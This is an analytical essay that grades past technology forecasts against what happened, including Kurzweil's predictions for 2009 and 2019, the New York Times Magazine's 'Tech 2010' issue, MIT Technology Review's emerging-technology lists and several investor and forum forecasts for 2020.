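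Some of the arithmetic in Kurzweil's review is also generous. He had forecast that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them inside appliances. His source put the average at about 30 per home. He adds 30 or more for the car, for a total somewhat over 60, and marks the forecast essentially correct. He also marks as correct his forecast that "at least half of all transactions" would take place online, largely because of financial markets, where currency trading alone came to more than $3 trillion a day, although a reader in 1999 would more likely have thought of shopping.

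Finally, Kurzweil says his dates referred to decades, not exact years. He argues that his critics usually think a technology is centuries away or impossible, so if it arrives four years late, his forecast was still better than theirs. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a technology will ever exist. But Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, and that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. A forecast accurate only to the decade would not have been precise enough for an entrepreneur who had planned a business around self-driving highways in 2009.

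### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, using the book's forecasts for 2019, which were made twenty years ahead rather than ten. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the verdicts were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% undecided, 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". The share judged at least weakly true was 24%, down from 42% for the 2009 forecasts.

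The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they judged all five false. These were about virtual reality and touch at a distance, including a forecast that phone calls would routinely come with three-dimensional images. The two statements with the best ratings were forecasts that existing problems would persist, namely that there would still be an underclass and that privacy would still be a political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption.

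Luu thinks even 12% true is too generous. If one averages the ratings for each statement and rounds to the nearest point on the scale, only three of the 105 are true. But only 32 are false, because averaging pushes disputed statements towards the middle. Wrong predictions far outnumber right ones by either method.

A drop like this would be expected if Kurzweil's doubling times were too short, because the error compounds. If the true doubling time is eighteen months, a forecast that assumes one year will be about ten times too high after ten years and a hundred times too high after twenty. But the 2019 forecasts were also bolder, and different people judged them, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the longer horizon.

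### Other writers on Luu's scale

Luu scored other forecasters in the same strict way, which gives Kurzweil's 7% some context.

| Forecaster | What Luu scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | nine forecasts from 2004 | 50% |
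| Bryan Caplan, economist | Caplan's own tally of 23 bets | 100% |

Luu thinks the writers with poor records applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew their subjects only well enough for casual conversation, and seldom examined their mistakes. Kaku, for example, expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 and "quantum" technologies to take over. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Yegge, who worked at Amazon and Google, made forecasts about software and later graded them lower than Luu had.

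Luu criticises Kurzweil for looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what produced it. By the late 1990s chip engineers expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduates learned this in class. Kurzweil also rounded figures in his own favour. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu found that the actual rise at the time was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise never came close to the rate Kurzweil forecast.

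Knowing a subject well plausibly makes for better forecasts, but Luu's comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia and then, because all of them did badly, picked the accurate forecasters from memory, and people remember those who turned out to be right. Luu thinks this doesn't explain Yegge's record, because Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge's forecasts mostly looked five to ten years ahead and described moderate changes, and there are only nine of them, so changing the verdict on one moves the score by 11 percentage points.

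Caplan's 100% is a different kind of measure, because he waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. One of the 23 bets was at a hundred to one in his favour, and he won another, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a month. Luu observes that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is almost certain, so it would have been no use to a person in 1999 who wanted to know what computers would be like in 2009.

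Luu argues that boldness does not excuse Kurzweil's low score, because the forecasts that came true were mostly safe ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that more deaf people would get cochlear implants. This argument is convincing for Luu's list, but less so for the 2009 forecasts as a whole, because Kurzweil's bold forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer was very nearly on time.

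### The subjects Kurzweil got right more often

Kurzweil rates 22 of his 26 forecasts about computers as correct or essentially correct (85%), compared with 14 of 19 about business and economics (74%). At least two of the three forecasts he admits were wrong, the intelligent roads and a trillion-dollar Microsoft, are in the business group. Large samples of expert forecasts also show a gap between computing and other fields.

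The marks Kurzweil gave his own forecasts are too generous to prove much, but several of the computing forecasts were accurate even by a stricter standard. By 2009 laptops were outselling desktop computers and were far lighter than before, and nearly all could connect to the internet wirelessly. People could buy or rent music, films and books as files. Even IEEE Spectrum accepts the forecast of lighter portable computers in many shapes and sizes, and objects only to his further prediction that they would be built into earrings.

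He did worse with medicine. He made the modest prediction that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help reduce cancer. But in the book, an interviewer from the future also tells him that such drugs have eliminated most cancers as major killers, and Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to make that prediction. IEEE Spectrum calls this having it both ways.

In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader who had also graded the forecasts ten years earlier thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. By 2020, speech recognition and translation apps were good enough for ordinary use, while the carbon nanotube chips he forecast for 2019 showed no sign of arriving. The reader's assessment is fair for 2019 but fits 2009 less well, since dictation was then among the clearest misses and raw computing speed was close to the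 forecast. Kurzweil's 2009 forecasts were most accurate for things that could spread as files or as features of devices people were already buying, and did badly when they required people to give up their keyboards or governments to rebuild their roads.

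## The New York Times Magazine's June 2000 issue on the technology of 2010

On 11 June 2000, The New York Times Magazine published "Tech 2010: A Catalog of the Near Future", a special issue on the technology of 2010. It had 32 articles and several columns, with bold titles such as "The Car That Won't Crash" and "The Weatherman Who Is Always Right".

In *Wave of the Future, Same Old Story*, McGee reviewed the issue as popular culture and recorded many of its predictions, but had little interest in whether they would come true. On the day the issue appeared, readers of the technology forum Slashdot discussed it in *The Times' Crystal Ball, Set To 2010*, where one reader listed all 32 article titles. The scores below are based on that list, passages quoted by McGee and forum readers, and later reports about each technology, not on the original articles.

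### Ten stories scored

Most of the titles read like existence claims. The magazine's introduction went further and described "devices that will be filtering into the mainstream", which is an adoption claim, and McGee points out that the magazine wrote "will" rather than "may". Wherever a title allows it, the table treats the prediction as an existence claim, which is easier to satisfy. The table covers the ten stories with some evidence of both the promise and the outcome.

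| Story | Claim and kind | In 2010 | Now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Car That Won't Crash | Cars that can't crash (existence) | Automatic braking in a few models | Cars still crash | Wrong |
| The Scanner That Will Run Your Kitchen | The kitchen makes dinner while its owner works (existence) | Laboratory concepts | Not a normal household appliance | Wrong |
| The Doctor That Floats in Your Bloodstream | Tiny machines diagnose and repair the body (existence) | Early research | Not part of ordinary medicine | Wrong |
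| The Severed Limb That Regrows Itself | People regrow lost limbs (existence) | Fingertips at most | Still a research aim | Wrong |
| The Genius Who Sticks Around Forever | Apparently, a brain chip records a life for replay (existence) | Not possible | Not possible | Wrong |
| The Train You're Never Late For | SkyTran pods take passengers straight to their stop (existence) | No network | No network | Wrong |
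| The Mall Where Every Price Is Negotiable | Shoppers can bargain over everything (adoption) | Some shoppers haggled | Fixed prices are normal | Wrong |
| The Only Book You'll Ever Need to Read | Electronic paper replaces ordinary paper (adoption) | Print still dominant | Paper still common | Wrong |
| The Company Where Everybody's a Temp | A firm staffed only by temps (existence) | Temps common, all-temp firms unclear | Unclear | Cannot be judged |
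| The Mind That Moves Objects | Brain electrodes move a cursor (existence) | Already done by 2000 | Still experimental | No credit |

None of the eight clear cases is a hit, but they include several of the issue's wildest promises, so they are weak evidence of its overall hit rate. Some verdicts also depend on how one reads the story's title. Kissell, in *Urban Monorail Systems*, says the train story is about SkyTran, a proposed network of small pods on overhead rails. Grist's *Personal rapid transit*, written when phones already had apps, still describes what the company said it could build. But ULTra, a rival design on Kissell's list, began carrying passengers at Heathrow Airport in 2011, so a reader who takes the story as a forecast of pods in general could call it right.

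The prediction about the mall was more clearly wrong. Cabinet (2009) describes an active minority of American hagglers who got discounts on cars, hotel rooms and even hot dogs, mostly by asking politely. Nearly every American workplace has some temps, according to a book review from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Having some temps is well short of everybody being one, but a single firm staffed only by temps would confirm the title.

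The accuracy of the other 22 stories is undecided. They were about a teddy bear that knows its owner's name, a lawn that never needs mowing, makeup that changes your identity, a jet that sees the runway, an infallible weatherman, a tongue with perfect taste, a gun that won't kill, a detective every jury believes and a surveillance camera that picks out criminals. Others were about a suit as cheering as Prozac, a soothing day trader, an unbreakable code, an unforgeable document, a genetic report card for embryos, a bathroom brain scanner and a sports coach. The rest were about a watch, a phone that "puts New York in Montana", a revived dead celebrity, a destined blind date, an elevator with no wait and a life-saving French fry.

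Some of these would probably do better. One person in the watch story wanted a wristwatch with internet access, a telephone and a button for paying. Smartwatches now do all this, but they became popular only after the ten-year window closed in 2013.

### Cars that cannot crash

Part of the technology was already on sale when the issue came out. At about that time, The Irish Times' *Self-driving car fantasy may be moving into reality fast lane* reported that the new Mercedes-Benz S-class used radar to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Mercedes, Ford and the parts maker Delphi also had prototypes that could brake and steer to avoid danger.

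The automatic braking in that prediction reached buyers about ten years later. MIT Technology Review's *Crash Avoider* (2009) describes a system, due in the 2010 Volvo S60, that used radar and cameras to detect vehicles up to 170 metres away and pedestrians up to 30 metres away. It sounded an alarm, and if the driver did nothing, it braked at full force.

Such a car can still crash. A car braking hard, at about 8 metres per second squared, needs roughly 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. With 30 metres' warning, it would stop in time for a pedestrian on a city street but not on a fast road. Scientific American's *Crashless Cars* used the more careful phrase "difficult to crash". In August 2011, AIwire's *Car of the Future Doesn’t Crash* still placed the crash-proof car in the "not-so-distant future".

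The forecast is therefore wrong, although a lenient scorer might call it partly right. According to McGee, the story concluded that safety at very high speeds would mean "ceding control of the machine to computers". The Volvo system did take control, but only just before a collision.

A crash-proof car would have been enormously valuable. IEEE Spectrum's *Keeping Cars from Crashing* put the yearly toll of accidents at 10 million or more injuries and 1–3% of the world's economic output. One Slashdot reader thought there were simpler ways to reduce it, such as bumpers at a standard height, breath tests before known drunk drivers could start their cars, and a ban on cars capable of 150 miles an hour. The reader didn't explain the estimate that these would save 10,000 lives a year, but the point was sound. If the aim is fewer deaths, self-braking cars should be compared with regulation, which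 a story about one device is unlikely to do.

### The kitchen that cooks

Slow cookers could make dinner while their owners were at work long before 2000, so the kitchen story must have meant something more, presumably a kitchen that helps choose the meal and manages the cooking.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were working on such a kitchen. The Los Angeles Times article *MIT's Kitchen of the Future* describes a glass counter that would read electronic tags on packages, calculate the quantities for cookies and start the microwave oven. A refrigerator would order groceries, and a digital nose would suggest spices. McGee lists MIT's Media Lab among the magazine's sources, though it isn't clear whether the kitchen story relied on this project.

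Most of these inventions could handle information, such as reading a label or ordering more milk, but couldn't prepare food. Smithsonian magazine's *Will the Kitchen Please Shut Up!* describes a talking oven mitt in the MIT kitchen that announced "Hot and ready to eat!" under a lamp. Commercial products also focused on information. According to Dr. Dobb's, Electrolux's "Screenfridge" had a web browser, a barcode scanner for ordering food, and software that suggested recipes based on the fridge's contents.

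There was also some doubt about whether people wanted to be spared the work. One person quoted in the magazine's story said that shelling peas was a way to unwind. MIT Media Lab's *Counter Intelligence* (2001) complained that people were abandoning the hearth "for a meal on the run", and aimed to make the kitchen the centre of family life again. A machine that cooks while everyone is out would not obviously help with that.

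The predicted date for automatic cooking kept getting later. Gizmodo's *In a Cashless Future, Robots Will Cook (1996)* reprints part of a New York Times article from January 1996 in which kitchen robots make lunch in 2006. Four years later, the newspaper's magazine looked ahead to 2010. In 2010, The Independent's *2010* reported on another Media Lab concept, a food printer called Cornucopia that would store, combine and cook ingredients in layers, and quoted a description of it as possibly "the next major revolution in food preparation".

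### Medical robots inside the body

The medical story described the largest change. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, quoted a New York Times article describing "infinitesimally small computers" that would diagnose diseases and repair cells. That article is almost certainly this one, since the institute and McGee both quote a phrase about changing "what it means to be human".

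In the magazine, 2010 was at best the date of a first step toward the medical machines. "Some industry researchers" expected molecular circuits, which are electronics built from molecules instead of silicon, to be in mass production by about then. The medical machines would come later. They would still have needed power and a way to find the right cells, and would have had to pass safety trials.

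Others gave later dates at the time. The same Foresight page reports that Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, thought nanotechnology was probably twenty years away. He was an enthusiast who imagined people drinking three million artery-cleaning machines with their orange juice.

A Slashdot reader gave biological reasons for doubt. Scientists could read a gene's sequence but could seldom predict the shape or function of the protein it produced, which made it hard to design working machines from proteins. The immune system might also attack anything foreign in the blood. The reader was right not to expect fast progress within ten years.

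In 2010 researchers were still working on how to build such things. On 30 March 2010, Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots on paper, received what his own biography calls the first patent on diamond mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond structures by placing atoms mechanically. The patent covered a possible manufacturing method, not a medical device. Researchers working on nanomedicine in the laboratory had more modest aims. MIT Technology Review describes one, Baker, who hoped to begin trials of gene therapy using dendrimers. These are branching molecules that can carry genes into cells, but they have no computer and don't repair anything by themselves.

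### Dates of thirty and fifty years

Several of the magazine's sources promised nothing for 2010. McGee found that a doctor thought limbs might be regrown in perhaps thirty years, if laboratory researchers could work out how. An expert on memory chips also thought it would take perhaps thirty years before a person's life could be replayed. A third researcher, who had experimented on mice, thought people might be able to choose their skin colour in perhaps fifty years.

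Whether a forecast counts as wrong depends on the date it is judged against. Limb regrowth is wrong as a forecast for 2010. *Why Fingertips Might Grow Back But Entire Limbs Won't* (Yong, 2013) explains that children can sometimes regrow a fingertip if some nail remains, but that a severed arm won't grow back. As a thirty-year forecast, limb regrowth has a window from 2021 to 2039, nine years either side of 2030, so it is too early to mark it wrong. The Saturday Evening Post's *Our Better Nature* (2026) reports that one team believes it may be close to the secret of human limb regeneration. The skin-colour forecast has a window from 2035 to 2065.

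The magazine chose the date on its cover, and a reader who skimmed the titles would have come away with forecasts that the scientists had not made. The scientists' statements were also conditional, and McGee calls them "compounded ifs". Replaying a life, for example, would require a chip that records the brain's chemical reactions and then a way to play them back. If each step had an even chance, the chance of achieving both would be one in four, even without a ten-year deadline. The supposedly unbreakable quantum code was conditional in a different way, because its developers could not yet send it more than thirty feet.

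### One inventor per story

McGee says almost every story was reported the same way. The writer asked an authority (usually a company head, a doctor, a professor or someone at the Media Lab) what the future would bring and accepted the answer. Hardly anyone asked a second expert whether the device would work or whether people would want it. Doubts appeared only in the last paragraph, with no further discussion.

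The story on electronic paper is a partial exception, because its writer also mentioned a competitor at Xerox. But the competitor was developing a similar ink and promised a product the next year, so the second source had much the same reason to be optimistic as the first.

Independent experts were available to consult. Two months before the issue, *What If Cars Could Drive Themselves?* (Shladover, 2000) had appeared in a University of California magazine. It began by noting that futurists had imagined driverless vehicles since the early days of cars. A second opinion could also have improved the aircraft story, which suggested that planes without human pilots would need no cockpit windows and could therefore have better-shaped noses, leading to a fleet of 1,000 supersonic jets. McGee replies that noses had little to do with the defeat of supersonic airliners in the United States. Fuel use,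 pollution and sonic booms mattered far more, and the story dealt with the booms in one sentence, by keeping supersonic flight over the oceans.

Inventors also need money, and a confident article in a famous magazine can help them raise it. McGee compares the stories with an advertisement for shoe insoles on page 109, which also offered an amazing discovery in exchange for cash but came with a money-back guarantee. The comparison is unfair to scientists who openly said their work would take thirty or fifty years, but it fits better for sources who were trying to build companies.

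*Future Stuff* also relied on inventors, and about a quarter of its clear cases in the earlier sample were hits. But its inventors mostly had a product to sell, while the magazine often went to laboratories whose work was at an earlier stage. The further a product is from being sold, the more the forecast depends on things the inventor doesn't control, such as regulators, competitors and the price of parts. Even a product that seems close to sale can be delayed. Hadley, the researcher in the magazine's story about a tanning drug, injected himself with it in 1984 and turned brown, but he also lost ten pounds and had a lasting erection. Sixteen years later, the magazine was still describing the drug as a future product.

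McGee also complained that the devices, which would manage their owners' share portfolios, mow their lawns and speed up their commute, suited wealthy New Yorkers. McGee had no children, lawn, car or shares, and found little of use. This weakens the promise that the devices would become mainstream, because a device that solves a problem only the well-off have will struggle to spread beyond them. It doesn't make a prediction that a device will exist less likely to come true, since rich customers often pay for the first models.

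### What Slashdot readers doubted

The reader who sent the issue to Slashdot thought it was "way cool", but Slashdot, in a note below the message, called ten years "awfully optimistic" for some items. Many of the replies were jokes. The serious ones were often about whether people would use the inventions, a question the inventors had reason to skip. One reader noted that good encryption was already available and few people bothered with it, so an unbreakable code would not bring privacy to the masses unless it took no effort to use. Another expected self-driving cars to take much longer than ten years because people would be afraid to give up control.

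A third reader attacked the Moller Skycar, the flying car that *Future Stuff* had given odds of 100% for 1991. The reader wrote that it had been "about two years from flying for a quarter century" and had cost more than $100 million.

In *We're one step closer to William Gibson's vision*, a post on another forum, MetaFilter, grumblebee (2000) welcomed the story about brain electrodes as a step towards the mental link with computers in Gibson's novels. A second user replied that people had been connecting pointing devices to brain signals for years. This user argued that detecting a signal from the brain is a different kind of problem from feeding experiences into it, so success at the first doesn't show when the second will be possible.

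The sceptical readers succeeded mostly by finding weak points in other people's forecasts, which is much easier than making good ones. Their own forecasts were less impressive. One reader expected the programming language Java to be dead within ten years, and another thought everyone would be wearing data glasses. Readers also dismissed the internet watch because it would be easy to lose and awkward to type on, but manufacturers were able to work around these problems.

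### What the issue left out

By 2010 smartphones and social networks had changed daily life far more than anything in the table. None of the 32 titles is about a social network, a search engine, online video or downloaded music. But the same week's newspaper had an article, recommended by a Slashdot reader, about musicians who gave songs away online.

The issue came closer to describing the smartphone than its titles suggest. A Slashdot reader who had finished the watch story said it was really about people who used internet phones for quick questions, short notes, music and video calls to distant friends. The story quoted a young owner, Tanimoto, who was surprised by "how quickly it has become a necessity". The magazine had found people who already lived somewhat as people would in 2010, although its headline was about a watch. Another Slashdot reader came closer to predicting the smartphone,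 citing a hand-held device in the science fiction series *Earth: Final Conflict* that served as a phone, organiser and limited internet portal. The reader thought such devices might soon be common.

The rest of the list is less certain, because the titles may not show everything the articles cover. But McGee, who had the whole issue, found no discussion of poverty, unemployment caused by technology, energy conservation or global warming. The magazine's later format, an annual survey of ideas, may have suited the internet better than a catalogue of devices, which has no natural place for something that millions of people write together and nobody buys. Mediaite's *Revisiting the New York Times’ 2001 “Year In Ideas”* notes that the first survey, in December 2001, included an internet entry called "Populist Editing".

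## Magazine, newsroom and forum forecasts from around 2010 for 2020

Around New Year 2010, magazine editors, journalists, forum users and a technology investor published forecasts for 2020, and several of them later graded their own. The results can be compared, although the writers chose their forecasts in very different ways.

### MIT Technology Review's ten technologies

Every year the editors of MIT Technology Review name ten technologies they expect to matter. They drew the 2010 list from their previous year's reporting. The magazine explained at the time that "emerging" meant a technology was leaving the laboratory and coming to market but in most cases was not yet widely used. Most of the ten therefore already existed in some form, and the open question was whether they would spread.

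MIT Technology Review's *Editor’s letter* (February 2020) describes the magazine as good at predicting big trends but "not so great at specific products". Each 2010 entry in the table has two scores to test this, one for the general idea and one for the product or method the magazine featured.

| 2010 entry | General idea by 2020 | Featured product or method |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time search | Right: search engines show very recent news and posts | Wrong: Google closed its version in 2011 |
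| Mobile 3-D | Wrong: phones have flat pictures | Wrong |
| Engineered stem cells | Right: laboratories use them to study disease and test drugs | Right |
| Solar fuel | Wrong: microbes don't make competitive fuel from sunlight | Wrong: the company closed in 2017 |
| Light-trapping solar cells | Right: solar power became far cheaper | Wrong: ordinary silicon panels did it |
| Social TV | Partly right: viewers discuss shows on Twitter | Wrong |
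| Green concrete | Partly right: some plants put carbon dioxide into concrete | Wrong: the company failed in 2012 |
| Dissolving electronic implants | Wrong: not in ordinary medical use | Wrong |
| Dual-action antibodies | Right: several drugs bind two targets | Wrong: Genentech's early candidate failed in trials |
| Cloud programming | Right: most new software runs in the cloud | Wrong: the featured language stayed in research |

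Five of the ten general ideas came true, but only one of the ten products did. These counts support the editor's verdict, but the comparison favors the general ideas, because someone who knows what happened can easily find a broad version of a forecast that came true. "Solar power will get cheaper" was also a much safer forecast in 2010 than "silver nanoparticles will make it cheaper".

Much of the original wording was cautious. The media release, which New Atlas reprinted, said only that the microbes "could allow" biofuels to compete with fossil fuels, and Nanowerk (2010) described the solar cells as an advance that "could help". Mullins, who did not count "could" as a forecast, would have excluded both. The introduction copied in Embedded Blog's *Ten emerging technologies from MIT* (2010) made a definite adoption claim, that phones "will take 3-D mainstream", which was wrong.

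The three big trends the editor cites as successes are data mining, natural-language processing and microfluidics (moving tiny amounts of liquid through channels on a chip). All three come from the magazine's January 2001 list, whereas the failed products come from 2010. So the editor was comparing broad subjects after nineteen years with narrow products after ten.

The 2001 list was also fairly accurate after ten years. *MIT Technology Review "crystal ball" issue looks at 10 areas* (McCullagh, 2000) relayed a summary saying that the technologies would "soon have a profound impact". Data mining, biometrics, digital rights management and natural-language processing were all in wide commercial use by the early 2010s. Brain-machine interfaces were not, nor were the robots that build more powerful robots, which *Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried, 2000) highlighted for CNET's readers. However,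 data mining was an easy prediction because it is a whole field, and a field is almost certain to find some use within ten years.

The magazine's own staff have disagreed about Social TV. The 2020 letter jokes that we do have it, and "it's called Twitter". MIT Technology Review's *The thinking behind the 10 breakthrough technologies* calls the forecast wrong, because people tweet about a broadcast while watching it but Twitter and television have never merged. A January 2026 article, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Breakthrough disruptive technology ‘flops’* (2026), says the vision was good but the technology of the day was a poor way to achieve it. The editors had meant a product that joined television and social media, so "partly right" is a generous verdict.

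### An investor's 86 claims

At the end of December 2009, Sam Lessin, now a technology investor, published 86 specific claims about 2020. He chose only some of them to review in Slow Ventures' *My 2020 Predictions* in 2015 and *Grading My 2010 Predictions* at the start of 2020. The table covers 19 claims with reasonably clear outcomes and mostly follows his own verdicts.

| Kind of claim | Right | Wrong | Hit rate |
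|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: a leading firm or habit stays | Google in search, Facebook in online identity, Apple at the expensive end of hardware, laptops, email | none | 5 of 5 |
| Adoption: a change already under way continues | phones replace cameras, subscriptions replace owned media, personal data moves to the cloud, video calls grow | none | 4 of 4 |
| Adoption: a leader loses its hold, or something new takes over | the payment app Venmo | search becomes a commodity, messaging opens up, hardware becomes cheap and open, Google takes over television, robotics and nanotechnology enter daily life | 1 of 6 |
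| Effect | privacy becomes a major issue, Amazon and Facebook become antitrust targets | very high unemployment, very expensive energy | 2 of 4 |

In total, 12 of the 19 predictions (63%) were correct. The rate for all 86 is probably lower, since people tend to remember their better predictions, though Lessin is frank about the bad ones.

Some of the hits also reflect the forecaster's own habits. He scores the laptop and email as correct because he still mainly uses a MacBook and Gmail, though he admits his messaging habits are not the global norm. For most of the world, the phone had become the main computer by 2020. He had expected to do only a quarter of his typing and tapping on a touchscreen, an estimate he already called "seemingly crazy" in 2015.

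Lessin made his best forecast worse when he reviewed it in 2015, halfway through the decade. He had originally written that Amazon and Facebook would become antitrust targets. By 2015 he had worked at Facebook, and he no longer expected this because new rivals such as Snapchat were growing so fast. Both companies were targets by early 2020, and Battelle Media's *Well That Was A Year* (2020) records that the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that December. Lessin had five more years of evidence in 2015 but gave too much weight to the latest part of it.

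### Forum users and their odds

Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had a thread of predictions for the new decade. *Hall of Fame* later used a language model to grade the forum's threads from December 2015. The thread examined here is LessWrong's *New Year's Predictions Thread*, where users were asked to attach probabilities where practical. It drew 446 comments.

Ten years later, LessWrong users reviewed the predictions. One reviewer in *2010s predictions review* found most of them "quite wrong" and noted that other users had called them overconfident at the time. Many of the rest expected little departure from existing trends, such as a forecast that American health spending would roughly follow existing projections. Actual spending was somewhat lower than projected, at $3.6 trillion.

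One user was 90% confident that films would cross the "uncanny valley" within the decade, so that computer-generated people would no longer look creepy. The same user gave video game characters a 5% chance and humanoid robots 1%. The reviewer's main counterexample to the film forecast is *Rogue One* (2016), whose digital actors disturbed many viewers. If all three are scored as not having happened, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0001. Their average, the Brier score, is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 the user would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. The film forecast accounts for nearly all of the error, and the other two were nearly perfect.

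Another user expected culture to split into thousands of niches, so that the biggest films, books and albums would take a smaller share of sales. The user later judged this forecast "completely wrong across all media". The thread's users also missed Bitcoin, which was then a year old. According to the review, hardly anybody at the time saw it as more than an interesting experiment.

### News forecasts and their real horizons

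At the end of 2019 many newsrooms ran articles about what people had once expected of 2020. CNN is useful because it names the outlet and year of most of its examples, and the years show that many are not ten-year forecasts at all. Wired's prediction that people would vote electronically from home dates from 1997, Discover's that written signatures would be "considered quaint" from 2000, and the Observer's conscious, superhuman computer from 2005. (Estonians have in fact been able to vote online from home since 2005, so even Wired was right about one country.)

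Other forecasts for 2020 were made too late to count as ten-year predictions. The Columbian's *How did tech firms’ 2020 predictions pan out* includes a 2014 estimate by the phone-equipment maker Ericsson that 90% of people over six would own a mobile phone by 2020. The article compares this with a figure of 67% for the whole population. Excluding young children, about a tenth of the world, would raise that to roughly 74%, still well short of the forecast.

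Seven of the forecasts in these and similar articles looked between eight and eleven years ahead.

| Forecast for 2020 | Source | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private citizens will have flown round the Moon | Eric Anderson of Space Adventures, in Space.com, 2009 | Existence | Wrong |
| There will be "serious plans" to send people to Mars | Elon Musk, in Space.com, 2009 | Existence | Right |
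| People will wear electronics printed on their skin | Ian Pearson, futurist, 2009 | Adoption | Wrong |
| People will control devices through brain implants | Intel researchers, about 2009 | Adoption | Wrong |
| All big-budget games will be made for 3D screens | An analyst, in TechRadar, 2010 | Adoption | Wrong |
| Microsoft's Windows will lose its dominance | Joe Wilcox, in Betanews, 2010 | Adoption | Partly right |
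| Computing everywhere will use almost no energy | Intel, 2012 | Existence | Wrong |

Only one of the seven forecasts was correct, which is a poor result, and that one required only a plan, which Musk presented in 2016. But the journalists were looking for entertaining failures, so they would not have included a correct but unremarkable forecast, such as one from 2009 that most people would still drive their own cars.

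Journalists can also be lenient when they grade predictions. PC Gamer's *What people in 2010 thought gaming would be like in 2020* gave the film director Steven Spielberg an A− for calling virtual reality "the new platform for our gaming future", while conceding that this was yet to be seen. It based the grade on a new headset and one forthcoming game, which show that the technology existed but not that it had become the main way to play.

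Few people wrote "by 2019" or "by 2021" rather than "by 2020". The futurist Will Higham said in ITPro's *2020 vision* that round numbers let forecasters be vaguer. Another futurist, Brian David Johnson, always looks ten years ahead because that is "just too far".

### Open platforms, fallen giants and home robots

Lessin's largest mistake was to expect that the services people used most would become open and interchangeable. He was partly right about the technology. Other companies arguably caught up with Google's basic search results, and anyone could build a messaging app. But people stayed where their friends, files and settings already were, and the leading companies worked to keep them there. He concluded that a company can stay dominant even after its technology becomes a commodity.

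Wilcox made a similar mistake about Microsoft. In a May 2010 column quoted in MacDailyNews' *Joe Wilcox* (2010), he wrote that "the Windows era is over" and compared the company to IBM in the 1980s. He was right that computing was moving from the desktop to phones and online services, and Android phones overtook Windows computers in web use in 2017. But Windows still ran most desktop computers in 2020, and Microsoft, which had started selling online services itself, was worth more than a trillion dollars.

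*The Teenies*, a blog post about the 2010s, forecast that the market for graphics cards would collapse because the cards would become more powerful than consumers needed and ordinary processors might take over their work. The forecast accounted only for existing customers. Researchers found that graphics chips were good for training neural networks, and the leading maker, Nvidia, became one of the world's most valuable companies.

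Home robots failed for a different reason: nobody could yet build a good one. CNN quotes a 2006 summary of expert opinion predicting that robots and artificial intelligence would "almost completely take over physical work" by 2020. Pearson points out that some car factories now have almost no people in them. Engineers can arrange a factory to suit the robot, but a home robot has to cope with whatever is on the floor. The successful household robot was the vacuum cleaner, which was already on sale in 2010 and hardly needs to handle objects.

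Pearson estimates that artificial intelligence advanced 35–40% more slowly than he had expected, and partly blames the recession. In 2005 he had allowed fifteen years for the development of a conscious, superhuman computer. At the slower pace he estimates, it would take 23 to 25 years and arrive between 2028 and 2030.

3D printers are a particularly clear example of a technology that arrived but was not widely adopted. The futurist Tom Cheesewright expected every home to have one, as homes had inkjet printers in the 1990s. ITPro put recent sales at about half a million a year, compared with 217 million phones from Apple alone. Cheesewright, who has an engineering degree, enjoys his own 3D printer but thinks the machines are still "pretty flaky" for everyone else.

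### Phones and video calls

The forecast that people would use the internet mainly on phones was among the best of the period, and Telstra Wholesale's *2020 tech predictions* rates it "spot on". The forecast extended a trend that was already steep. Early Indications (2010) put smartphones at 21% of the American phone market in late 2009 and projected nearly a third by early 2011. The number of mobile websites had grown from 150,000 to more than 3 million in two years. By 2019, about four in five American adults owned a smartphone.

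Predicting that phones would spread was easier than predicting what they would change. Lessin's list did not mention mobile apps, although Apple had opened its App Store eighteen months earlier. He explained in 2015 that games and other trivial apps dominated the charts when he wrote the list, and that he had not realised how powerful it would be to have distribution and payment in one place. His predictions about television, music and messaging were all less accurate because he overlooked apps.

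He underestimated the increase in his video calls, expecting to make five times as many by 2020 when, by his estimate, he made about twenty times as many. He also underestimated how much of his personal data would be in the cloud, expecting the share to rise from 30% to 70%, but it reached 99%. He forecast that he would take only 200 photographs a year because he expected people to switch to video. People did record more video, but they recorded more of everything else too, and he took about 200 photographs a week, about fifty times his forecast.

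### Verdicts that the pandemic changed

Nearly all these reviews appeared before the coronavirus spread widely. Lessin's review first came out in The Information, where the list of his columns places it before his first column about the epidemic, so lockdowns did not contribute to his success with video calls. Later in 2020, millions of people who had never joined a video meeting were doing so every day. A forecast that such calls would become routine for office workers was still arguable in 2019 but became plainly right.

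The social TV prediction also looks more accurate if it is scored at the end of 2020. By then, streaming companies including Amazon and Disney had introduced ways for friends in different homes to watch together and chat. This was close to what the 2010 advocates had proposed, so the prediction that social TV would exist came true a few months after the editor mocked it in the letter. Social TV did not become the normal way to watch television.

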